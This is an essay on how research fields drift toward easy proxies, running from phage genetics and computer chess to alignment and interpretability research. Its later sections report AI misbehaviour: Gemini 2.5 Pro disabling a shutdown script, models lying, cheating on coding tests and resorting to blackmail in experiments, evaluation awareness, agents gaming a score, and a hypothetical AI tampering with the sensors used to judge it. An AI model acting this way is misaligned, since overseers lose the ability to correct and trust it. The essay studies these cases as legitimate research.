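According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) that autumn to learn the genetics of fruit flies, then the established way to study heredity. He could not get through the papers, and complained in an interview published as *How It Was* that "every genotype was about a mile long". He had also missed a seminar on phages by a colleague, Emory Ellis, so he went to ask what it had been about. Ellis showed him a dish covered with a lawn of bacteria, in which each virus particle had made a hole a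 millimetre wide overnight, so anyone could count the viruses by counting the holes. Delbrück said this went beyond his wildest dreams of doing simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology", and he switched from flies to phages.

The early experiments followed from the question of how one virus becomes many. Ellis and Delbrück infected bacteria all at once and counted the phages at intervals, which showed that a single particle produced about 200 new ones in half an hour. They then separated the infected cells to see how many phages each released.

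In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria asked how bacteria become resistant to phages. Either contact with the phage made a small share of them resistant, or a few had mutated before exposure. Researchers could not observe this directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the phage. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures from a few cells each and comparing them. If contact caused the resistance, every culture should contain about the same number of resistant bacteria, apart from sampling variation. If mutation caused it, the number would depend on when the mutation happened. A mutation in the last doubling leaves one or two resistant bacteria, while one that happens ten doublings earlier leaves about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The counts varied far more than sampling could explain, as the mutation hypothesis predicted.

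The National Academy of Sciences memoir calls this the first real evidence that bacteria inherit through genes, as higher organisms do. It also tested whether bacteria could serve as a proxy for those organisms. Many biologists believed that bacteria adapted to their surroundings and passed the change on. If they had been right, biologists might have learned nothing about genes in flies or people from experiments on bacteria and their viruses.

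### A common set of viruses

Until 1944 most phage researchers worked on viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare their results. Delbrück negotiated what the memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* calls a "phage treaty". Its signatories agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Bacterial viruses or bacteriophages*, a review from the period, lists this focus on a few viruses as one reason for the field's then-recent progress.

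This agreement did for phage research part of what a benchmark does for AI research, but it standardised only the material. It gave laboratories no score to compete on, and growing more phages than a rival was not an achievement. Members impressed one another by showing something new about how phages multiply, and above all by convincing Delbrück, a severe critic. *Delbrück*, a Caltech profile in Engineering and Science, reports that for thirty years biologists asked themselves "What will Max think of it?"

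The first strong evidence about what genes are made of came from outside the group. In the early 1940s, Oswald Avery and his colleagues found that DNA from one strain of pneumonia-causing bacteria could permanently change another. Delbrück had visited Avery and knew about the work, but he had expected the active substance to be a sugar, which could not have been the general basis of heredity. He called the result a total shock. Some biologists accepted it, but others suspected that a trace of protein in the samples had caused the change.

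In 1952 Alfred Hershey, another leading member of the group, and Martha Chase addressed the same doubt using phage T2, which is little more than DNA in a protein coat. They labelled the protein with radioactive sulphur, which DNA lacks, and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, of which protein contains almost none. They let the labelled phages infect bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to shake off whatever had stayed outside the cells. Most of the sulphur came off, but most of the phosphorus had entered the bacteria. The separation was not perfect, but the experiment and Avery's result together persuaded many biologists that genes are made of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA the next year.

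The Caltech profile describes a "fairly direct line" from the first counts of phages to the double helix. Avery's work suggests that biologists might have reached the double helix without phages, though perhaps more slowly, so it is hard to say how much the phage group contributed. Still, experiments on the proxy brought biologists closer to their target, which is not true of most proxies.

Delbrück left phage research in the early 1950s, when he thought others could continue it well, to study how cells sense the world. He chose another simple system, the fungus *Phycomyces*, which grows towards light, for the same reasons he had chosen viruses. He again gathered a group and taught a summer course. But *Phycomyces* has never become as important to the study of the senses as phages were to genetics, so remembering the question does not ensure that the simple system will answer it.

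### Why computer scientists chose chess

When the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess in 1965, he called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces what became of this idea.

The mathematician Claude Shannon had given the technical reasons for choosing chess in 1950. It has exact rules and a definite goal, and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Chess also had prestige because, as the Computer History Museum points out, the pioneers of AI belonged to a long tradition that located intelligence in logic and problem-solving, and chess seemed to be the purest example. Herbert Simon, one of those pioneers, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have got to the core of human intellectual endeavour. In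 1958 he and Allen Newell insisted that the program had to make good moves for the right reasons, because the purpose was to simulate human thought.

No computer can examine every possible chess game. By Ensmenger's figures, an average game lasts 84 turns with about 38 legal moves at each, which makes more than 10¹³² possible games. Shannon described two ways to limit the search. A program could examine every move but look only a few turns ahead, or it could select promising moves, as a person does, and follow them further. He preferred the second, which he thought closer to intelligence, but he worked out only the first in detail.

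The method he worked out is called *minimax*. The program scores each position at the limit of its search, for example by counting a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can leave White three points ahead or five points behind. After the second, Black can leave White one point ahead or level. Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so the first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0, and White should play the second. The program works backwards in this way from the last positions it can reach to the present one.

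Minimax was easy to program and robust. It also improved as computers got faster, because a faster machine could look further ahead without any new ideas from programmers. Around 1970, the leading chess programmers stopped having the computer select promising moves and had it examine every move instead.

### How winning replaced understanding

By then researchers could measure their progress exactly, because chess already had numerical ratings, tournaments and rules for settling disputes, and programs could compete on the same terms as people. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 to the first program to beat a reigning world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examining 200 million positions a second. Psychologists had found that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely mostly on recognising patterns. Deep Blue played chess very well, but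 its method explained almost nothing about how people play.

A month later John McCarthy, a founder of AI who had written chess programs himself, reviewed a history of computer chess that ended with Kasparov's victory over Deep Blue in their earlier 1996 match. He wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila", which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

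McCarthy supported this with three things that human players do and the leading programs no longer did. People consider only promising moves. They also notice when a move is bad for the same reason as one they have already rejected. An early Soviet program could do this to some extent, but the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times. Finally, people divide the board into regions, think about each, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where a person would play almost as well as before but a program that examined everything could not search far enough to play well. He thought researchers would have learned much if tournament programmers had not given up on these mechanisms.

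He conceded that examining every move had made the programs better, because the early ones sometimes discarded good moves. This is why the drift was so hard to resist. At each point the programmers made the choice that won more games, and only someone who still cared about thought would have called it a loss. (McCarthy later learned that even Deep Blue did some selecting, deep in its search.)

The field also had warnings. McCarthy proposed new kinds of competition in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989). The notes for *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at a major AI conference, described a planned talk on areas that chess researchers had neglected because they approached the subject as competitors and engineers. In 1997 McCarthy suggested limiting programs to one second a move on identical computers, so that only better ideas could win. Each proposal would have changed what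 the score measured, but none replaced the ordinary tournament.

Ensmenger's view is close to McCarthy's. He says the methods that won tournaments distracted researchers from work that might have led to more general theories. In his account, computer chess never had a revival like the one in research on real fruit flies. That research also became dull once mapping the flies' chromosomes was routine, but biologists then brought wild flies into the laboratory and used them to study how genes spread through populations.

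This verdict is uncertain for two reasons. Fruit flies also led geneticists to neglect some questions, since they suited the study of inheritance better than the study of embryonic development. And Ensmenger records that many other areas of AI failed to develop in the same decades, so it isn't clear that the people who worked on chess would have achieved more elsewhere. The case that chess was a diversion is strongest if we compare tournament programming with a different way of studying chess. As McCarthy noted, researchers such as Barbara Liskov and Donald Michie used the game to investigate particular kinds of reasoning, but tournament programmers took little interest in this work.

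### What later game-playing programs owe to chess

Ensmenger wrote when the best Go programs were no better than a strong amateur. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind later adapted the method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to prove theorems. Kasparov argued in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that the approach might carry over from games to any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated", meaning roughly any field in which a computer can produce its own practice material.

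Research on games contributed to DeepMind's game-playing programs, but chess research made up only a modest part of that contribution. Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned draughts from its own games in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's program learned backgammon the same way in the early 1990s. Go programmers developed the kind of search that AlphaGo used, because minimax had not worked for Go. The neural networks came largely from work on recognising images. DeepMind took Shannon's general scheme of searching ahead and scoring positions from chess, along with strong conventional programs to play against. Both were useful, but Shannon had published the scheme before anyone had run a chess program.

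These systems also showed that McCarthy was right that the tournament programmers had given up something valuable, but only partly right about what it was. He had said that champion-level play was possible with far less computation than Deep Blue used. AlphaZero beat the best conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, though training it took thousands of specialised processors. McCarthy had also said that a Go program would have to select its moves, and AlphaGo did. But he had called dividing the board into regions absolutely necessary for Go, and nobody built that into AlphaGo.

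AlphaZero doesn't answer Simon and Newell's question either. It shows that a machine can learn to select good moves, but it wasn't designed to think as people do. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without explaining how the protein folds. Whether the later systems redeem computer chess depends partly on whether the field aimed to build intelligent machines or to understand human intelligence. The founders wanted both and expected that achieving one would lead to the other.

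### Incentives that cause drift

Computer chess gradually moved away from studying thought, without anyone deciding that it should, because year by year the people in the field did better if they worked on winning.

Part of the reason was that chess programs' results were easy to compare. A program that gained a hundred rating points had clearly improved, while researchers who worked on language or reasoning had no similar measure to show. This mattered most when money was short. In the 1970s the Lighthill Report, a critical report to the British research council, led to cuts in AI funding around the world. Ensmenger says that tournaments let researchers demonstrate steady progress in public. Chess matches also made a good spectacle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had mocked chess programs for losing to a ten-year-old, so AI researchers arranged for him to play against a program. He lost,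 and they celebrated, although he had never claimed to be a good player and the game had no bearing on his argument.

Funders found it hard to justify chess as research. In the 1970s McCarthy told a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's chess program could help with recognising complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. McCarthy suspected that large companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

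Phage researchers faced such pressures too. Ellis gave up phages after a year and went back to tumours in mice, apparently because his fellowship was for cancer research. Delbrück was luckier, because when he took a job teaching physics, the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology.

Fields also drift when newcomers learn to improve the proxy without learning the question it was meant to help answer. From the late 1970s, thousands of hobbyists had computers that could run minimax. They could improve a chess program by adjusting how it scored positions, without having heard of Simon's hopes for computer chess. Their tinkering was useful, but all of it was aimed at winning games.

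Phage research also needed recruits, and in 1945 Delbrück started a summer course that trained more than 400 people over 26 years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a mathematics test. Many of the physicists who joined came because they had read *What Is Life?*, a short book in which Erwin Schrödinger discussed Delbrück's early ideas about the gene. They were already interested in genes when they started working with phage, whereas the chess hobbyists were interested in chess itself.

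A field could get quick, countable results without losing sight of its question. Phage experiments gave numbers overnight, which is a large part of why Delbrück liked them. Phage researchers had to interpret those numbers before anyone would care about them, whereas a chess program's rating counted as a result without any interpretation.

### Can stepping stones be planned?

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two AI researchers, would dispute that it helps to keep an ambitious goal in view. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards a great discovery rarely resemble it. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers, and someone in the nineteenth century who wanted a computer and judged every project by its resemblance to one would have ignored their work. They think people can plan their way to modest goals, but for ambitious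 ones should collect whatever is new and interesting and see where it leads.

They had reached this view partly through experiments in which they evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. When they kept the programs that brought the robot closest to the exit, it tended to get stuck in nearby dead ends. The robot got out far more often when they instead kept the programs that took it somewhere new.

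The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a related argument in 2025. DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, had published a post explaining how it now picks tasks for their likely effect on safety. Ngo commented that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before inventing their theories, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

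The phage group's history gives some support to this side. Delbrück had first hoped to discover what genes are by studying mutations caused by radiation, but he admitted in his Nobel lecture that success came by another route. He took up biology hoping to find a paradox as deep as those of quantum physics, and there wasn't one. He also opposed Watson's move to Cambridge to work with Crick because he thought the project uninteresting, as Watson recalled at a meeting reported by LabLit. Avery's work on DNA came out of research on pneumonia. Phage research later led to tools that nobody had been trying to develop. *Lessons from bacteriophages part 1* (Asija and Teschke, 2018) traces one of the techniques behind the human genome project to the defences that bacteria use against phages, and the gene-editing system CRISPR comes from another of those defences.

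Delbrück sat on a Caltech committee that chose projects for the Hixon Fund, which was meant for research that would do something about juvenile delinquency. Every year the committee struggled to find a project with even a remote connection to the subject. It eventually gave up and used the fund to appoint Roger Sperry, whose studies of the two halves of the brain later won a Nobel Prize. The appointment diverted the fund from its aim, but hardly anyone would now wish that the committee had been stricter.

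But examples like these come from looking back at successes. Every discovery draws on a great deal of earlier work, so anyone who traces its history will find steps that didn't resemble it. That history doesn't show how many similar steps led to no discovery. Suppose scientists carry out 1,000 projects out of curiosity, of which 1 per cent lead to a breakthrough, and 100 projects aimed at a particular question, of which 5 per cent do. Historians will find ten breakthroughs from curiosity and five from aimed projects, and may conclude that curiosity works better, although each aimed project was five times as likely to succeed.

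People also forget the failures. Biologists had published on phages for more than twenty years before Delbrück began studying them. Thomas Anderson, who later joined his group, said he must have read many papers in those days but could remember only three, all by Delbrück. He described the rest as a mud-flat of conflicting reports and pointless polemics.

Stanley and Lehman's maze result needs a similar qualification. Searching for novelty worked because the maze's outer wall limited where the robot could go. When they removed that wall, the robot could keep finding new places by wandering away, and searching for novelty nearly always failed, as did aiming for the exit. Science has no such boundary, although researchers can create something like one by deciding which questions they care about.

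The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because keeping a question in view is different from planning how to answer it. Newton and Darwin had no theory of how their work would change the world, but they knew what they were trying to explain. Delbrück was often wrong about how to reach the answer, but he seldom doubted what the question was, so he recognised the importance of Avery's result when it arrived from another field, even though he had expected something else. Stanley and Lehman would presumably also object to what happened in chess, where a single measure of progress decided which ideas survived. But they would reject any demand that each project show its connection to the target. Watson's project, which Delbrück disapproved of but fortunately could not forbid, suggests that they would be right to.

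Open exploration therefore works best when many people can try different things with few resources, nobody can yet say what progress would look like, and someone can notice an unexpected find. It suits a small field with a deadline less well. Darwin could spend twenty years on his theory because nothing terrible would happen if he took thirty. Ngo's objection to ten-year plans is strong if the most dangerous AI systems are several decades away. If they are less than ten years away, a deep theory that takes twenty years will come too late.

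## Whether alignment researchers have kept their question in view

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most researchers in his field work on problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives advanced AI.

Part of Wentworth's explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she isn't making progress, and moves into AI governance. Bob spends those months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. After this happens enough times,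 the field is full of researchers like Bob, although nobody decided that his problem mattered more than Alice's. Wentworth suspects that AI companies select theories in a similar way. If a chief executive wants to reach AGI first and consults two safety thinkers, he will adopt the views of the one whose theory lets him keep racing.

Wentworth also thinks that people turn away from hard problems as soon as they glimpse them, which he calls flinching. His example is Carol, who notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to judge it. Suppose the system runs a chemical plant, and its developers train it to keep the gauges in the safe range. If it can control the gauges, they will look fine whatever is happening in the tanks. The developers would normally notice a fault, change the training and check again, but here they can't notice the fault or check the repair. Carol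 briefly wonders whether anyone could train the system without trusting the sensors at all, which Wentworth considers the real question, but she has no idea where to begin and goes back to something easier. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and let them form their own community, because he says they can see where to start on such problems.

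The essay explains how alignment research could have been diverted but doesn't establish that it was. Wentworth says he takes that claim as given and links to other essays for the arguments. He also says that selection would favour easy problems whether or not they were the right ones. Flinching is hard to test because he holds that someone who flinches will always find a justification. A researcher who gives good reasons for her choice of problem then looks the same as one who gives bad reasons. Later reviewers of the essay were divided. One thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of solvable problems. Another found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem.

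### Replies to Wentworth

One reader accused theorists instead, arguing that the field had waited too long to run experiments, which became the right method once there were capable models to test. Early theoretical work on alignment relied on analogies with evolution and on idealised agents, which might have unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between their reasoning and the outside world. By the mid-2010s it was becoming clear that neural networks were not like this, and even a correct theorem about such agents would have given engineers nothing to use. The same reader suggested that theory attracts people because it is more fun than running experiments. If so, theorists can also avoid necessary work because it is tedious.

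This is a good defence of experiments on neural networks, but it only partly answers Wentworth. We can learn a great deal about today's networks from experiments and still not know what to do about a system that can corrupt the evidence. Another reader suspected that the two sides meant different things by "alignment".

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compared alignment with AI research as a whole. For years many language specialists insisted that neural networks only imitated the surface of intelligence, so making them bigger was no progress towards the real thing. When GPT-2 wrote a passable article about unicorns, nobody could be sure whether this was a step towards general intelligence or just an amusement. Gao also pointed out that most papers at any AI conference contribute nothing to general intelligence, but the few that do have been enough to advance the field alarmingly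 fast. Bad work and bad incentives in a field therefore don't show that nobody in it is doing good work.

Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is poor, but said that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao replied that this had also been true of language model research, where the scaling papers that now look most important attracted little notice when they came out.

The comparison shows that specialists can dismiss work as irrelevant when it is a step toward their goal. It doesn't show how often they do, since we remember language models because they succeeded. The two cases also differ because researchers could test scaling by training a bigger model and seeing what it could do, while alignment researchers can't test their methods by building a system that outwits its overseers.

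Gao and Wentworth did agree that interpretability might be on track to help with the hard problems, though Wentworth said this would take about ten times as long as he expects people to have. He dismissed model organisms and research on supervising stronger systems, at least in the forms he had seen, as practically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. Yet interpretability researchers have given the most detailed account of their own drift.

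### Sparse autoencoders

At each step, a language model's internal activity is a list of numbers, a few thousand in a small model. A single number rarely stands for one idea. The usual explanation is that the model represents many more features than it has numbers, by giving each feature a direction in the space of possible activity and using only a few at once.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that researchers train to recover these features. It approximates the activity x by a weighted sum,

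x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where each d is the direction of a feature and each z, never negative and mostly zero, is how strongly that feature is active. In the standard design, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first part is the *reconstruction error*, the distance between the real activity and the approximation. The second part keeps the description sparse by penalizing every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers judged a new design by whether it had a lower error than older ones with the same number of active features.

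An autoencoder can do well on both reconstruction and sparsity without finding the features the model uses, as researchers had hoped it would. Suppose a model represents "French" by the direction (1, 0) and "legal text" by (0, 1), so a French contract produces the activity (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two features reconstructs the contract exactly, using each at strength 1. Its sparsity penalty is 2λ, where λ is the weight on the total feature strength. Another autoencoder has a single "French legal text" feature, which points diagonally and also has length 1. It reconstructs the contract just as exactly with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. The second autoencoder therefore has the lower training loss, even though the model represents "French" and "legal text" separately.

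Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this kind of failure with artificial data. They invented 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, mixed about 20 at a time, and trained four leading designs of autoencoder to recover them. They measured reconstruction by

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the activity).

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs scored about 0.71, although one had recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, one design recovered 99.9 per cent, while another found only three of the 3,200 and still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

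Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a control similar to a placebo. They trained autoencoders in which they fixed each feature's direction at random, kept it near a random starting point, or fixed at random what would activate the feature. If the standard tests detect real learning, ordinary autoencoders should have scored much higher than these.

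| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well an AI model can describe what activates a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each version of the placebo still trained part of the autoencoder, and the one that kept directions near their starting points let them turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to capture a good deal of real structure. The small gaps therefore don't prove that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, but they do show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

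### What the DeepMind team found

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes Google DeepMind's interpretability team spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had hoped autoencoders would give a readable version of any activity inside a model, which would have made most other interpretability work easier. It found designs with lower error, but could not say how much the improvement mattered. Zero error would have been ideal but was not achievable, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before autoencoders became useful, or what they would then be useful for.

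The team learned more by testing autoencoders on a practical task. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on an attempt to use them to detect harmful user requests. They looked for a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that they could compare autoencoders fairly with other methods. The main alternative was a *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools available, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results.

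They expected the probe to do better on requests like those in its training data. They thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data. But the linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar requests, ranking a harmful one above a harmless one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A detector that used about 20 of the autoencoder's features did well on familiar requests and clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also lost information that mattered. When a linear probe was given only the reconstructed activity, its score on this ranking measure fell by about 0.002 for familiar requests and about 0.05 for unfamiliar ones.

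Autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless examples included questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this, which also helped the linear probe, so they admit the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders.

They also found a flaw in a common measure of how interpretable an autoencoder is, the average score across all its features. Someone could build an autoencoder with an excellent average by including a huge number of rarely active features that each stand for a particular pair of words, while a few unreadable features that are always active do most of the reconstruction. Weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active would reveal the problem.

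Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They changed direction because other groups had similar disappointments with other tasks, such as making a model forget something. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, though the paper shares two authors with the DeepMind report. They collected 113 classification tasks and tested whether adding autoencoders would help someone who already had five standard methods. They found no consistent gain with scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels or unfamiliar test sets. Newer autoencoders had better reconstruction scores than older ones but did not do significantly better on the tasks.

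In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, who say they had wanted autoencoders to win, describe how often they nearly reached the opposite conclusion. When they let the autoencoder detectors combine information from a whole passage, the share of tasks on which these detectors won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the rival method the same advantage.

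A reader objected that even a perfect autoencoder might fail this test. Whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, may depend on dozens of the model's features, so a detector limited to a few would miss it. The reply was that the results matter little to anyone who wants autoencoders only to find things nobody thought to look for, but that people had hoped for much more. Google DeepMind came to the same view. Researchers have used autoencoders to find things they didn't expect, such as features that mark whether a model knows facts about the person or place being discussed. When researchers already know what they are looking for, simpler tools have usually worked better.

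The DeepMind team reduced its work on autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. In most historical cases we can only guess what the neglected alternative would have achieved, but here we know part of the answer. Linear probes were available all along and beat autoencoders on the tasks that researchers had hoped autoencoders would make easier. For those tasks, the effort to reduce reconstruction error looks like a diversion, though the discoveries are a reason not to say this of autoencoders in general. The team changed course after little more than a year, whereas computer chess went on for decades after people first complained that it had drifted.

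### A procedure for choosing proxies

The December 2025 post sets out a procedure that might have caught the problem sooner. Researchers first choose a *North Star*, a clearly stated intermediate goal that would help AGI turn out well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a *proxy task* that they can attempt on today's models and that gives a clear result. For this North Star, the task might be to take a current model that behaves well because it recognises tests and remove that effect.

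A Google DeepMind team considers a proxy task good only if success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards the North Star, or ultimate goal. Lowering reconstruction error fails this test because the team could not name a North Star that it served. Finding a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model does better. But the team points out that in the best-known version of this exercise, the investigators had a set of documents that included the suspicious training material, so some of them succeeded by what amounted to a clever text search.

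Researchers should also try simple methods first. The team did this when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions, to finish a set of mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When told that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team never needed to look inside it. The same instruction does not always work on some of OpenAI's coding models. The team's best example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suppressed this awareness with a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

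The procedure lets a team explore something interesting for a period set in advance, ideally about two weeks. The team should then look for a proxy task that would show whether its ideas are right. The task can be as simple as predicting what a change to the prompt will do. If the team can't find one, it may extend the period once and should then move on.

Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work, is warier of proxy tasks. Lindsey finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. In one of his projects, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found anything they could test, so a strict two-week limit might well have ended the project. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it is likely to find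 something wherever it looks, and that most researchers can't count on doing the same.

### Noticing that a proxy has drifted

The team knows that people can over-optimise a proxy task. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that lies without writing this. The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does.

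One reviewer pointed out in 2026 that the post doesn't explain how anyone would detect drift. It doesn't specify who would check, when they would do it or what result would count as drift. The criterion for a good task doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on what researchers would believe, and they can be wrong. In the early 1980s, many cardiologists would have said that suppressing extra heartbeats was progress towards preventing sudden death, so by this criterion it was a good proxy task.

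The team's history suggests a more definite rule. It learned that reconstruction error was a poor guide by testing autoencoders on a separate task, against a strong rival method, with a prediction that could fail. Researchers could schedule such a test when they adopt a proxy, and say beforehand which result would make them drop it. This wouldn't catch every kind of drift, since the second task is also a proxy, but the test would happen even if nobody had doubts about the first one.

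*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a different worry, that measurable tasks will crowd out understanding. It describes two scoreboards, one for learning how models work and the other for improving some safety measure. Researchers who look inside models put in a lot of effort and are then compared with people who got similar results by rewording a prompt. Over time, only the second scoreboard counts. The essay's example is a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that trains a model to translate internal activity into ordinary English. Its developers warn that the translation can describe thoughts that are not in the activity. The essay says such a tool may therefore fail both as an explanation and as a safety monitor.

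The example shows that a tool can be disappointing by both measures, but it doesn't show that pressure to improve a measure caused this. DeepMind's procedure also allows proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. The worry is still reasonable, because tournaments had much the same effect on computer chess.

### The case for understanding everything

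Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that a scheming model may behave the same as an honest one, in which case only its internal workings will distinguish them. He also argues that AGI will probably differ from current models, so people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. He compares working without this understanding to fixing a program by changing settings until the error disappears.

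Gao agrees that a field needs to measure its progress, and thinks this one can. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs. They can also isolate the *circuit*, the set of parts they think produces a behaviour, disable everything else, and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 the best-known circuit for one simple behaviour used more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in small models it trained specially to be easy to understand, so the comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage.

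These are better proxies than reconstruction error because they test an explanation by intervening on the model. But Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones. One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, since a capable model contains more detail than any person could absorb. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for partial understanding, it isn't clear how he differs from the pragmatists. Another commenter defended him, arguing that a safety measure loses its value once developers optimise against it, because models learn to hide whatever it detects, and that understanding might be less vulnerable to this.

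Google DeepMind regards ambitious work as one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop, but still disagrees with Gao about how to judge it. The team would judge it by its results on practical tasks, as it judged autoencoders. Gao would accept better explanations of small models as progress, even if those explanations have no practical use yet. His position is easier to defend if understanding small models makes larger ones easier to understand, which he expects but can't yet show.

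*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from the same month, proposes to avoid the choice by training AI assistants to interpret models. An assistant would learn to predict, say, what happens when someone disables part of a model, which it could do well only if it had learned how the model works. People would then ask the assistant about the model. This would put far more effort into interpretation than human researchers can, but it would also optimise one proxy very hard, and people would have to trust the assistant's answers.

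### Jan Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks the field is on the right track. His essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) treats automated audits as the best overall measure of alignment so far, though a "very imperfect" one.

Leike was nervous in early 2025 because developers were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, and the first models trained heavily this way lied, cheated on coding tests and resorted to blackmail in experiments. By the end of the year, the audits showed large improvements in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He was most impressed by how little this took. Anthropic added some examples of good conduct and some training tasks aimed at misconduct by agents, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate of that misconduct was essentially zero.

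Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness makes it an awkward model to start from. Leike answers that Anthropic later found training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. With that data removed, the model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement was real, at least for this model and on these tests, but weaker evidence about situations that the audits don't cover. A few months after the essay appeared, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations.

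Leike doesn't claim that this progress solves the hard problem, because people can still read and understand what today's models produce. With a superhuman system, he writes, alignment would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". But he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than solve that problem themselves. They could check its work because the model would be working at a human level in a field they know. If people could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, so could the model.

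He admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks that call for judgement, and research is such a task. He hopes to avoid this problem by giving automated researchers goals that can be scored, such as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong supervision, or by letting them try many ideas and repeating the experiments behind the most interesting ones. The first approach can go wrong, as it did when some of Wen and colleagues' agents gamed that score.

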